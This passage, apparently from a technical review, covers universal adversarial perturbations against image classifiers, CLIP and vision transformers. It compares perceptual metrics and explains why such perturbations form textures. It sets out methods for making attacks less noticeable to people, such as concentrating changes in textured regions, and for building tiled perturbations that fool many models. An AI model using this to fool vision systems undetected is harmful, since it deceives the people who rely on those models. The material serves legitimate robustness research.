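PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match. The uniform shift, random grain and stripes in the equal-norm example each change every value by 16 steps, so all three have an MSE of 256. Dividing 255² by 256 gives about 254, which makes the PSNR 24.05 dB. Changing every value by 8 steps gives an MSE of 64 and a PSNR of 30.07 dB, whatever the pattern. PSNR cannot rank the three patterns because the MSE is the squared L2 norm divided by n, and their L2 norms are equal.

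PSNR indicates how much of the allowed perturbation an attack used. Any perturbation within 16/255 has a PSNR of at least 24.05 dB, and a PSNR well above that means the attack changed many pixel values by less than the limit.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two images window by window. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the perturbed image, a program computes the mean brightnesses μ, the variances σ² and the covariance σxy:

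SSIM = [(2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂)] / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)]

The ratio of the first factors in the numerator and denominator falls below 1 when the average brightness changes, and the ratio of the second factors falls below 1 when the contrast or pattern changes. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, that keep the overall ratio stable in dark or flat areas. The program slides the window across the image and averages the results. A common window is 11 pixels square and gives the most weight to its centre.

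On a flat mid-grey area with a brightness of 128, the formula separates the three perturbations clearly:

| Perturbation | PSNR | SSIM on a flat area |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift of +16 | 24.05 dB | 0.99 |
| Stripes of ±16, 8 pixels wide | 24.05 dB | about 0.48 |
| Random ±16 | 24.05 dB | about 0.19 |

The grain scores so low because the original window has no variance and therefore no covariance with the perturbed window. The perturbed window has a variance of about 250, so the second factor is 58.5 / (250 + 58.5), or 0.19. If the original window has a standard deviation of 30 steps, the same grain gives (1,800 + 58.5) / (900 + 1,150 + 58.5), or 0.88. SSIM therefore partly accounts for masking.

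SSIM's ranking of the stripes and the grain is less convincing. At actual size on a laptop screen, many viewers would probably find the stripes more obvious than the much finer grain. The basic SSIM formula has no term for viewing distance. Multi-scale versions, which repeat the comparison on smaller copies of the image, partly correct this.

### LPIPS

LPIPS stands for learned perceptual image patch similarity. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, set out the calculation as follows.

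A program passes both images through an image classifier and records the output of several layers. At each position in a layer, the output is a list of numbers, one per channel, which respond to features such as edges or textures. The program rescales each list to an L2 norm of 1, so that the comparison depends on which features are present and not on how strong the overall response is. It then divides everything in layer l by √(w·h), where w and h are the layer's width and height, so that a layer does not dominate merely because it has more positions. Joining all the layers gives one long vector φ(x), and the distance between the images is

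d(x, x + δ) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂

The original version of LPIPS squares the differences and applies weights fitted to human judgements of similarity, which Laidlaw and colleagues leave out, so values from the two versions are not comparable. Values also depend on the network. In their experiments, distances from AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, tended to be about twice those from the newer ResNet-50. An LPIPS figure is hard to interpret unless the paper names the network and the version.

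### How large a change must be to be seen

None of these measures gives a threshold below which people cannot see a change. Engineers working on image and video compression developed models that do, to discard detail without viewers noticing. These just-noticeable-difference models estimate the largest invisible change for each part of an image.

The first factor is brightness. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, use this formula, where L is the local brightness from 0 to 255 and B is the threshold in brightness steps:

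B = 17 · (1 − √(L/127)) + 3, if L ≤ 127

B = 3 · (L − 127)/128 + 3, if L > 127

The threshold is 20 steps in black areas, falls to 3 at mid-grey and rises to 6 in white ones. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, combine a brightness threshold of this kind with a second threshold, T, for local texture:

J = T + B − 0.3 · min(T, B)

To find T, they apply four filters that respond to edges in different directions, take the strongest response, and multiply it by a smoothed map of the image's edges. They subtract part of the smaller threshold because the two effects overlap. Their printed formula for B lacks the "+ 3" in the dark range, which would make the threshold jump from 0 to 3 at mid-grey. The example below therefore uses the version from Liu and colleagues.

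For a smooth patch of mid-grey wall, B is 3 and T is 0, so J is 3 steps. A patch of gravel with the same average brightness also has a B of 3. If its strongest edge response is 10 steps and its edge map equals 1, T is 10 and J is 10 + 3 − 0.9, or 12.1 steps. The table adds two smooth patches of other brightnesses and divides two common budgets by each patch's threshold. A result above 1 means the model predicts a visible change.

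| Patch | Threshold J | 8/255 ÷ J | 16/255 ÷ J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, mid-grey (L = 127) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Smooth, bright (L = 224) | 5.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Smooth, dark (L = 32) | 11.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Textured, mid-grey (L = 127) | 12.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

By this formula, a perturbation that moves every value by 8 steps stays below the threshold in smooth areas only where the brightness is under about 63. At 16 steps, the brightness must be under about 7, which is almost black. Viewers will therefore see a perturbation in a clear daytime sky that they would miss in gravel or foliage. The thresholds are only estimates, because the brightness formula comes from experiments with plain backgrounds and someone who looks for only a second can easily miss a change slightly above the threshold.

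Liu and colleagues account for texture more simply, by dividing the perceived size of a change by the standard deviation of the pixel and its eight neighbours. A change where that deviation is 2 then counts ten times as much as the same change where it is 20. They also weight the colour channels, at 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue, whereas the L∞ norm and PSNR treat the channels alike. With these weights, a change in green counts about five times as much as an equal change in blue.

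The remaining factor is how fine the detail is. A second model in the work of Wang and colleagues divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of cosine waves, as JPEG compression does. The threshold for each wave depends on the eye's sensitivity to that frequency and on the contrast already in the block, so a coarse stripe and a fine grain can have different thresholds on the same background.

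Wang and colleagues used both models to limit perturbations. Their baseline attacks, including one called DIM, could change any value by up to 14 steps. The texture-based version of DIM could change each value by up to 2.35 times its threshold J, which allows 7 steps on the wall and 28 on the gravel in the patches above. With attack success held at about 50%, the average quality rating from ten volunteers rose from 2.15 out of 5 for the baseline to 3.15 for the texture-based version and 3.58 for the frequency-based version. This was not a comparison under one L∞ bound, because 28 steps is twice the baseline's limit. It does show that an attack can be made less conspicuous, without being weakened, by moving the change to where people are less sensitive to it. There is much less room to do this in a universal attack, which adds the same δ to every image, because δ can be fitted to human sensitivity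 in general but not to the wall or gravel in a particular picture.

### Agreement with human observers

Laidlaw and colleagues ran the main test of whether LPIPS follows what people notice in adversarial images. They perturbed photographs from 100 ImageNet classes with seven attacks, each at three strengths. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw one version for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other version for a second, then decided whether the two were the same. The blank screen kept them from spotting a change by its flicker. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs.

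People called 4.1% of identical image pairs different. For attacks under an L∞ bound, the share was 7% at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. Across attacks, the share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with average LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet. The correlation was nearly as high with ResNet-50, and even an untrained network gave a stronger correlation than the L2 norm.

The 0.94 correlation is between averages, with at most 21 data points if each combination of attack and strength counts separately. It is good evidence that LPIPS can distinguish more visible attacks from less visible ones. But averaging removes most of the variation between images, including the effect of masking, so the correlation does not show that LPIPS can identify the more conspicuous of two perturbed photographs.

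Two of the seven attacks, PPGD and LPA, worked directly under a limit on AlexNet-based LPIPS. At the same limit of 0.5, people called 9% of the PPGD pairs different and 27% of the LPA pairs. Equal LPIPS limits therefore did not produce equal visibility, just as equal norm bounds do not, although PPGD may have stayed further below the limit than LPA did.

A year earlier, Sen and colleagues had reached the more negative conclusion that the distance between a deep network's representations of the images, like SSIM, did not fit human perception and did worse than the 3-norm. Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement.

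The size of the changes probably isn't the main one, because the 2019 threshold of about 4 steps per value for the fast gradient sign method lies within the range of 2 to 8 steps that Laidlaw and colleagues tested.

The two studies also judged measures by different standards. Sen and colleagues required a single threshold for each photograph, whereas a correlation of 0.94 requires only a strong overall trend. A measure can follow that trend closely and still be too imprecise to locate a threshold, so both results could be true of the same measure.

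The type of perturbation seems to matter most. Most of the 2019 patterns were artificial, and several changed only a small part of the picture. Averages over a whole image measure such changes poorly. One of the patterns was a rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels in an image of 299 × 299. Fewer than 0.5% of the 11-pixel SSIM windows touch it, so even if SSIM fell to 0 in all of those windows, the average would stay above 0.995. Random grain of ±4 steps over the entire image would lower SSIM to about 0.79 in flat areas. A viewer could find the two equally noticeable despite the different scores. LPIPS also averages over positions, so it should have the same problem with a small, strong change.

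Laidlaw and colleagues tested real attacks, most of which spread their changes over the image as a typical universal perturbation does, although none of the attacks was universal. They also generated each attack against a classifier trained to resist it, while Sen and colleagues attacked an ordinary one, so the resulting textures may differ. The "deep net" distance from 2019 may also not be the same measure as LPIPS. Both teams released their data, so someone could directly check how much AlexNet-based LPIPS varies across the images that the 2019 participants marked as just noticeable. Until someone does, LPIPS is a reasonable way to compare the average visibility of full-image attacks, but a poor basis for claiming that a particular image looks unchanged.

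### Reported values in recent papers

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, from August 2026, is unusually careful in its reporting. It gives the LPIPS network (AlexNet), computes SSIM separately for each colour channel, and reports both measures for the JPEG copy and the crop as well as for the attack:

| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG copy at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
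| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop, then resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The crop is much further from the original than the attack is when measured by SSIM, but not when measured by LPIPS. A small crop and resize shifts edges slightly, which lowers SSIM because it compares windows at fixed positions. The crop adds no texture, and a viewer without the original would have no reason to suspect it, while the attack can leave visible grain at nearly the same LPIPS.

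Mean LPIPS ranged only from 0.051 to 0.080 across the twelve combinations of four models and three image sets, but the worst single image reached 0.385, almost six times the overall mean. The lowest SSIM was 0.666. The attack computed a separate perturbation for each image, so the variation between images does not come from reusing a pattern. A paper that reports only the mean would omit these worst cases, which viewers are most likely to notice.

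In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) use universal perturbations to attack models that accept several images at once. Their budget is 12/255 in all experiments, and they report an LPIPS of 0.021, compared with 0.068 for the best-performing baseline. If the baseline had the same budget, this is another example of how much appearance can differ under one norm bound.

The figures are difficult to check, though. Ishmam and colleagues do not name the baseline, the LPIPS network or the images, and their appendix on imperceptibility refers to a table of loss-term weights. Their attack also perturbs only some of the images in each query, usually two, and they do not specify which images they averaged over. If they included the untouched images, whose LPIPS is 0, the average would be lower. With two of five images perturbed, for example, an average of 0.05 over the perturbed images would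 fall to 0.02 over all five. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that this attack at 12/255 is less visible than the August 2026 attack at 8/255, although 0.021 is less than a third of 0.067.

A PSNR figure would have helped explain the new attack's low LPIPS. An attack that uses the full 12/255 everywhere has a PSNR of 26.55 dB. A much higher value would suggest that the new attack scored low because it used less of the budget, and a value close to 26.55 dB would suggest that its pattern was less conspicuous.

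The choice of images can also bias a comparison. Tran and colleagues compute PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS only for images that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, so each attack's average covers a different set of images. In their ImageNet results against one defended model, an L2 attack lowered accuracy on 5,000 images from 69.96% to 65.00%, while their own attack lowered it to 31.70%. The first attack's average would therefore cover about 250 images and the second's about 1,900. The 250 are presumably among the easiest to attack. The comparison would be fairer with averages over the images on which both attacks succeed, alongside averages over all images.

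### Measures that do not need the original

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all measure similarity to an original, not naturalness. A landscape photograph flipped from left to right will score badly on all three, though it still looks like an ordinary landscape. An exact copy of a badly compressed photograph gets a perfect score and still looks bad. Just-noticeable-difference models have the same limitation, because they estimate whether a viewer could notice a difference from a given image.

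The Natural Image Quality Evaluator (NIQE) needs no original. It relies on a regularity in undistorted photographs: if a program subtracts the local average from each pixel and divides by the local contrast, the resulting values have a characteristic bell-shaped distribution. Noise, blur and heavy compression alter the shape. NIQE describes the distribution, and the relations between neighbouring pixels, with a list of features for each patch of the image. It then fits a multivariate normal distribution to the features, with mean ν₁ and covariance Σ₁, and measures how far this is from a distribution (ν₂, Σ₂) fitted beforehand to good photographs:

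D = √[(ν₁ − ν₂)ᵀ ((Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2)⁻¹ (ν₁ − ν₂)]

A lower score means that the image's statistics are closer to those of the reference photographs.

Wang and colleagues report NIQE scores and human ratings for three baseline attacks and the two modified versions of each. The NIQE scores and the volunteers' ratings gave the same ranking within every group of three. For the fast gradient sign method, for example, NIQE fell from 3.00 to 2.66 and then 1.56, while the average rating rose from 1.79 to 2.88 and then 3.79. The agreement was weaker between groups. The texture-based version of the fast gradient sign method had a worse NIQE score than the unmodified momentum attack (2.66 against 2.40), but people rated it higher (2.88 against 2.12). The volunteers rated each group as a separate series, which may partly explain the weaker agreement.

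These ratings can't establish that NIQE measures naturalness, because the volunteers saw the clean image beside the perturbed one for two seconds and rated visible distortion. The comparison also omits NIQE scores for the clean photographs, so readers can't tell whether 1.56 is as good as an unmodified image or only better than 3.00.

NIQE measures naturalness more narrowly than a person judges it, because it evaluates pixel statistics and not whether a texture belongs where it is. A faint weave across a face might look very odd but have statistics close to those of a photograph of cloth. A genuine photograph taken in poor light could score badly because of its noise. An image-and-text model can judge whether a picture looks natural in these respects from that picture alone, as GPT-4o did in the SCOOTER study, but with the weaknesses that study found.

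None of these measures detects a pattern that repeats across images, because each scores one image or one pair of images at a time. Suppose one attacker adds a new random array of ±16 to each of 1,000 photographs, and another adds the same random ±16 array to all of them. Without clipping, every image in both sets has a PSNR of 24.05 dB. The average SSIM, LPIPS and NIQE scores would also be nearly the same for the two sets.

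Finding the repetition requires comparing images. A researcher who has the originals can extract the perturbations and compute their cosine similarity. If the originals are unavailable, averaging the perturbed images may be enough, provided they all have the same dimensions. If the brightness at a given pixel has a standard deviation of 60 steps across photographs, averaging 1,000 of them reduces it to about 1.9 steps. Averaging does not reduce a fixed pattern of ±16 steps, so the pattern would stand out clearly in the average even if it was hard to see in any single image.

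## Theory: why one perturbation for many images tends to become a texture

Many universal perturbations that fool classifiers have bands, swirls or small motifs that recur across the frame, though a universal perturbation need not have any visible texture. A full explanation has to cover why one perturbation can work on many images and why the successful ones look so regular. The earliest explanation, from 2016, covers only the first part.

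### The 2016 algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build a universal perturbation v by correcting it one image at a time. It starts at zero. For each training image xᵢ, the program takes these steps:

1. If the classifier's answer for xᵢ + v already differs from its answer for xᵢ, move on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra step that changes the answer: Δvᵢ = arg min ‖r‖₂, subject to f(xᵢ + v + r) ≠ f(xᵢ).
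3. Add that step and project the result back to the norm bound: v ← P(v + Δvᵢ).

The projection P returns the nearest array within the bound. For an L∞ bound, it clips every value to the range from −ε to +ε. For an L2 bound, it scales the whole array down. The program goes through the images several times and stops once v fools the classifier on the required share of them.

The perturbations computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with an L∞ budget of 10/255, changed GoogLeNet's answers on 78.9% of new images and those of VGG-F, another classifier, on 93.7%. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed its answers on more than 30% of new images.

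Any texture in v must come from the way the classifier responds to photographs, because nothing in this loop favors a regular pattern. Clipping treats each value separately, and the extra steps depend only on where the classifier's prediction changes.

### Shared directions across decision boundaries

A decision boundary is the surface that separates images a classifier labels differently. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label takes the shortest path to the nearest boundary, so it is perpendicular, or normal, to that surface. If the normals for different images pointed in unrelated directions, a step towards one boundary would do little to cross the others, and the best universal perturbation would need to be about as large as a random one.

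Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a random perturbation needs an L2 norm of about 20,000, for pixel values from 0 to 255, to fool a classifier on a typical ImageNet photograph. Their universal perturbation for CaffeNet had a norm of 2,000 and fooled the network on about 85% of images, compared with 10% for random perturbations of the same norm.

To look for shared directions, they computed the normals for many images, scaled each to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of such a matrix show how many independent directions are needed to approximate its columns. The singular values fell much faster for the classifier's normals than for random columns, so most of the normals lie near a low-dimensional subspace. Images of this size have about 150,000 dimensions, yet a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of just the first 100 singular vectors fooled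 the classifier on nearly 38% of images not used in the calculation.

This explains why universal perturbations exist and why a few hundred images are enough to find one. The subspace also contains many useful directions, which fits the finding that reshuffling the training images gives a different perturbation.

Distances and directions alone can't explain why a universal perturbation has a repeating pattern. Suppose a program shuffles the pixels of every photograph by one fixed rule, and the classifier starts by unshuffling them. Its answers, the distances to its decision boundaries and the singular values all stay the same. The universal perturbation, shuffled by the same rule, works as well as before but now looks like grain. An explanation of the pattern therefore also has to consider how the network treats neighbouring pixels and different positions.

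### The pattern that most disturbs a layer

A network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the output of the one before into a new array of numbers. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the perturbation that most changes the output of one early or middle layer. For a small δ, the change in the output of layer l is approximately linear:

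f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x) ≈ J_l(x) δ

The Jacobian J_l(x) is a matrix that records how much each output changes with each pixel value. It differs from image to image, so a universal perturbation has to do well on the total:

maximise Σⱼ ‖J_l(xⱼ) δ‖_q^q, subject to ‖δ‖∞ = ε

If q is 2 and the bound is on the L2 norm, the solution is the top singular vector of the stacked Jacobians, which is also the top eigenvector of the average of J_l(x)ᵀ J_l(x) over the images. A pattern that moderately disturbs the layer on every image adds much more to the total than one that disturbs it on only one.

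Khrulkov and Oseledets used the L∞ bound and mostly set q to 10. To solve the problem, their program repeatedly multiplies a trial perturbation by the Jacobians, gives extra weight to the largest responses, multiplies by the transposed Jacobians and keeps only the sign of each resulting value. Every value of the perturbation therefore ends up at +ε or −ε, the largest change the bound allows. Storing the Jacobians for one layer and 64 images would take about 30 terabytes, so the program computes the products without forming the full matrix.

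With 64 images and a norm bound of 10/255, the best perturbation for VGG-19 fooled it on 60% of 50,000 validation images. Setting q to 5 raised the rate to about 63%. The 2016 algorithm needed roughly 3,000 images to reach 60%.

Many of these perturbations consist of edge-like patterns. Khrulkov and Oseledets found that the patterns closely resemble published feature visualisations (images optimised to excite a particular unit in a network) for an edge-detecting layer in GoogLeNet. They suggest that the perturbations ruin an early stage of image processing that many networks share. Consistent with this, the perturbation from VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 more often (60%) than VGG-16's own perturbation did (52%).

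A larger disturbance inside the network didn't always mean more wrong answers. In VGG-16, one layer had a singular value of 6,283 and a fooling rate of 50%, while an earlier layer had a singular value of 1,166 and a fooling rate of 52%. Layers are hard to compare because the scale of a layer's outputs affects its singular value. The objective also doesn't account for anything that happens after the chosen layer.

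The pattern also depends on the norm. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) uses the same objective but also limits how many values can be altered, so maximising a layer's response doesn't have to produce a texture over the whole frame.

### Why a convolution favours waves

The networks in these studies are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) argued in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that sharing weights this way makes the networks sensitive to regular waves.

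A single row of pixels is enough to show why. Take the filter (−1, 2, −1) and join the ends of the row, so that the last pixel is next to the first. The output at position n is

yₙ = −xₙ₋₁ + 2xₙ − xₙ₊₁

| Input | Values | Output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Wave of period four | 16, 0, −16, 0 | 32, 0, −32, 0 | 2 |
| Alternating pattern | 16, −16, 16, −16 | 64, −64, 64, −64 | 4 |

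In each case the output is the input multiplied by a number. For a wave xₙ = cos(ωn), that number is 2 − 2cos ω, which reaches its maximum of 4 for the alternating pattern. Changing a single pixel instead gives an output with a new shape. An input of 16 at one position becomes −16, 32, −16, whose L2 norm is only √6, or about 2.45, times that of the input. Any input to this filter is a sum of waves, and none can have a higher L2 gain than the alternating pattern.

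The filter determines which wave is best. For (−1, 0, 2, 0, −1), the gain is 2 − 2cos 2ω, so the wave of period four has a gain of 4 and the alternating pattern has a gain of 0.

Tsuzuku and Sato extend this to two dimensions and many layers. A real layer has several input channels, such as red, green and blue, and many output channels, so for each two-dimensional wave, a small matrix gives the gain from every input channel to every output channel. Stacking linear layers multiplies the matrices for the same wave and never mixes different waves, so the input that the stack amplifies most is a single wave with a particular balance of colours. The result still holds if the layers include batch normalisation, which only rescales and shifts each channel after training, or skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

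Many networks also reduce the resolution by computing the filter only at every s-th position. At that spacing some waves become indistinguishable, and the most amplified input can be a mixture of up to s² of them. Such a mixture is a tile of s × s pixels repeated across the image, and the tile's strength and sign may vary across the image as another wave. The linear theory therefore allows for repeated motifs as well as plain stripes.

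### The single Fourier attack

Tsuzuku and Sato tested the idea by using one wave as a universal perturbation. In their single Fourier attack, the attacker chooses only the wave's horizontal and vertical frequencies, trying different pairs on a batch of images and keeping the pair that changes the most predictions. This requires only the model's predicted labels, with no gradients or training data.

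For ImageNet, they used the same wave against four networks. The table gives the percentage of images on which each network changed its answer.

| Perturbation | Budget | GoogLeNet | ResNet50 | VGG16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| One wave | 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Signs of a wave | 10/255 | 44.1 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 39.5 |
| Best of the 2016 perturbations | 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
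| One wave | 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |

A plain wave did about four times as well as noise under the same L∞ bound. Replacing each value of the wave with +ε or −ε helped at ε = 10/255, probably because a smooth wave reaches the bound only at its peaks, so its L2 norm is about 1.4 times smaller than that of the ±ε version.

The wave was still less effective than an optimised perturbation. The comparison also put the 2016 perturbations at a disadvantage, because Tsuzuku and Sato applied ready-made arrays to networks they had trained themselves. The 2016 perturbation had reached 78.9% on the copy of GoogLeNet used to compute it. Sensitivity to single waves therefore explains a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

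Two other results connect the effect to convolution. Tsuzuku and Sato repeated the frequency search on a network of fully connected layers, which have separate weights for every pixel, and in most cases found no comparable sensitive frequencies. They also found that the 2016 perturbations were strongest at low and middle frequencies, roughly where the convolutional networks were most sensitive, although the 2016 algorithm does not use waves.

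However, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack changed at most 0.4% of answers for three of the four networks. On a collection of photographed house numbers, it changed none for VGG but 90.8% for WideResNet. Knowing that a network uses convolution is therefore not enough to predict how well a wave will work, because the training data and the other layers also matter.

### Objects in any position

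Waves explain why universal perturbations are regular, but not why many contain recognisable motifs. A simpler argument explains both. The subject of a photograph can appear almost anywhere in the frame, and many classifiers average their final features over all positions, so a motif that pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer in one place should do so in most places. An L∞ bound limits the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker can fill the frame with copies of the motif without exceeding the bound.

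Repeating a pattern can strengthen the attack even under an L2 bound. With k copies, each must be weaker by a factor of √k to keep the norm constant. If the classifier adds up their effects linearly, the total is k/√k = √k times the effect of a single full-strength copy.

This argument is an inference from how the networks work, but attacks that force a perturbation to repeat provide some evidence for it. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) attacked a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. They optimised a small tile and repeated it across the image, averaging the gradient over all tile positions as well as all training images, so each position acted as another training example. When the goal was to hide pedestrians, smaller tiles generally hid more of them in new images but disturbed more of the background.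 On the training images, the attack hid nearly all pedestrians at every tile size, so the smaller tiles did better because they generalised better to new scenes.

Metzen and colleagues also tried to make the model output one fixed street scene, with its buildings, road and cars in set places, whatever the input. Without forced tiling, the perturbation resembled the layout of the target scene, with mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the buildings and fences should be. At 10/255 it produced the desired label for 91.0% of pixels in new images. A universal perturbation therefore doesn't have to repeat across the frame. Repetition is useful when the attacker wants the same effect wherever the subject is.

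In *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied forced tiling to ordinary classifiers. They began with a universal perturbation for ResNet50 that looked like coral in the corners and had a less distinct texture in the middle. The classifier labelled most of the perturbed images "coral". Pasting one corner over the middle raised the fooling rate from 80.3% to 81.1%, and pasting four copies of a smaller piece raised it to 84.3%.

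They then optimised a tile directly, using 1,000 training images and a budget of 10/255. The table gives fooling rates in per cent on ImageNet's validation images. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network without the usual stack of convolutions.

| Tiles | Tile width in pixels | ResNet50 | VGG19 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 224 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 21.4 |
| 2 × 2 | 112 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 76.8 |
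| 4 × 4 | 56 | 89.9 | 92.9 | 42.6 |
| 8 × 8 | 28 | 92.7 | 86.6 | 37.2 |
| 16 × 16 | 14 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 31.3 |
| 32 × 32 | 7 | 54.0 | 79.4 | 24.5 |

Tiling helped with both convolutional networks until the tile became too small. A 7-pixel tile has only 147 values to adjust, compared with 150,528 for the full frame, and Huang and colleagues think 147 is too few to form an effective texture.

Every tiled perturbation is also a possible full-frame perturbation, so forcing the tiles to match can't improve the best result available on the training images. Tiling can only make a good perturbation easier to find or help it work on new images, so these gains don't mean that the best possible perturbation is tiled. Both effects seem to matter when data are scarce. With ten training images from ten classes, the fooling rate on ResNet50 was 22.0% without tiling and 71.7% with 8 × 8 tiles.

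Huang and colleagues also removed parts of finished perturbations. With 2 × 2 tiles, any one tile alone fooled ResNet50 on 19% to 23% of images, compared with 87% for all four, so the attack gains a lot from covering the whole frame. The similar results for the four corners support the idea that a motif works in many places, but position still made some difference. With 4 × 4 tiles, the four in the centre had a fooling rate of 33.5%, while groups of four along the edges had rates of 19% to 24%. The researchers attribute this to photographers tending to place the subject in the middle.

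### Nonlinear layers and image borders

The Fourier derivation assumes linear layers, but real networks contain steps such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. ReLU turns the wave 32, 0, −32, 0 into 32, 0, 0, 0, which still has a period of four but contains several frequencies. In practice the wave is added to a photograph, which affects where ReLU cuts it off, so the response is no longer the same at every position. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, mixes frequencies too. Tsuzuku and Sato think this is why two of their networks, LeNet and DenseNet, resisted the attack better than the others.

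Averaging over photographs may restore some of the lost regularity. In the L2 version of the singular-vector account, the best universal perturbation is the top eigenvector of

A = E[J(x)ᵀ J(x)]

If shifting a photograph only shifts the layer's response, and shifted photographs are as common as unshifted ones, then A treats every position alike, even if the layer is nonlinear. The eigenvectors of A can then again be waves. An image-specific perturbation involves no average over photographs, so the particular photograph determines where the layer is sensitive. This would explain why regular textures are more typical of universal perturbations. This inference combines the two accounts, and neither paper tests it.

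The same reasoning may explain why the five GoogLeNet perturbations from 2016 looked alike despite their low cosine similarities. If every position is equivalent, a shifted copy of a good perturbation works just as well, so different runs can produce shifted copies of the same texture.

The argument is limited because the best perturbation under an L∞ bound need not be an eigenvector of A. Symmetry then guarantees only that shifted copies of the perturbation work equally well, so it could still be a single motif in one place. The results for central tiles also show that positions in real photographs are not fully equivalent.

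Image borders are a smaller problem. The derivation joins opposite edges of the image, whereas most networks pad it with zeros. For a row of eight pixels padded with zeros, the input that the filter (−1, 2, −1) amplifies most is still an alternating pattern, but it is strongest in the middle and fades towards the ends. Its gain is 3.88, compared with 4 when the ends are joined. Borders can therefore weaken a repeating pattern near the edges without removing it.

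### Vision transformers and CLIP

Transformers are a more serious test, because many recent image models use them. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes the standard design. The network cuts an image into separate patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and uses the same linear formula to convert each patch into a list of numbers. It then adds a code for the patch's position and passes the sequence through further layers.

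The first step is a convolution whose filter moves 16 pixels at a time. The theory for layers with reduced resolution applies to it exactly, because the patches fit the image without padding at the borders. Since the patches don't overlap, repeating a 16 × 16 tile that strongly affects one patch affects every patch equally at this stage, which makes a repeated tile a natural way to disturb the first layer. The position codes then let later layers treat each patch differently, and the theory doesn't predict what those layers do.

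The tiling results for ViT-B/16 fit this only in part. Every tiled version beat the full-frame perturbation, but the 2 × 2 tiling, with 112-pixel tiles, did far better than any tiling with smaller tiles. This may be because a 112-pixel tile spans exactly seven patches, so each copy lines up with the patch grid in the same way. Tiles of 56, 28, 14 and 7 pixels don't span a whole number of patches. Huang and colleagues did not test tiles 16 or 32 pixels wide, which would separate the effect of alignment from that of size.

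Textures that suit convolutional networks also transferred poorly to the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Perturbations computed on the four convolutional networks fooled it on only 10% to 24% of images, with or without tiling. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) notes that recent studies have found limits to such perturbations on vision transformers.

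*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures which frequencies dominate the loss gradient in four transformers from CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Middle and high frequencies held between 89% and 95% of the gradient's energy, but they also make up most of the frequencies in an image. The paper's proposed defence uses a default cutoff radius of 40 frequency steps. A circle of that radius contains about 10% of the frequencies in a 224 × 224 image and 4.5% in a 336 × 336 one. The reported low-frequency shares of the energy are similar, at 10% to 11% for the three models with smaller inputs and 5.2% for the 336-pixel model. If the measurements used the same cutoff, the gradient's energy is spread almost evenly over all frequencies.

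Their attack experiment is better evidence of a preference. Perturbations confined to low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency ones at 2/255, and they left conspicuous wavy artefacts. These attacks were image-specific, so they don't show what a universal perturbation for CLIP would look like, but they suggest that smooth, broad waves are inefficient against these encoders.

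Universal perturbations for CLIP have more elaborate patterns than the linear theory suggests. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that they often contain shapes resembling buildings. For CLIP encoders further trained on aerial and satellite pictures, the perturbations resembled that imagery instead, so the training data influence the motif. The perturbed images received many different wrong labels rather than consistently "building", so the shapes don't work as a simple label. One speculation in the paper is that building-like patterns are especially disruptive to encoders trained on large web collections, but the makers of those collections have published too little about their contents to check this.

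## Controlled experiments on the patterns themselves

If convolutional networks are sensitive to regular textures, a texture designed without reference to any network should fool them too. Several research groups have tested this with patterns generated from formulas. Others have studied universal perturbations by feeding them to a network without an image, cutting them into patches, or recomputing them with a different loss or different photographs. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2023 and uses convolutional classifiers designed between 2012 and 2017, so its results may not hold for newer models.

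### Textures drawn by formula

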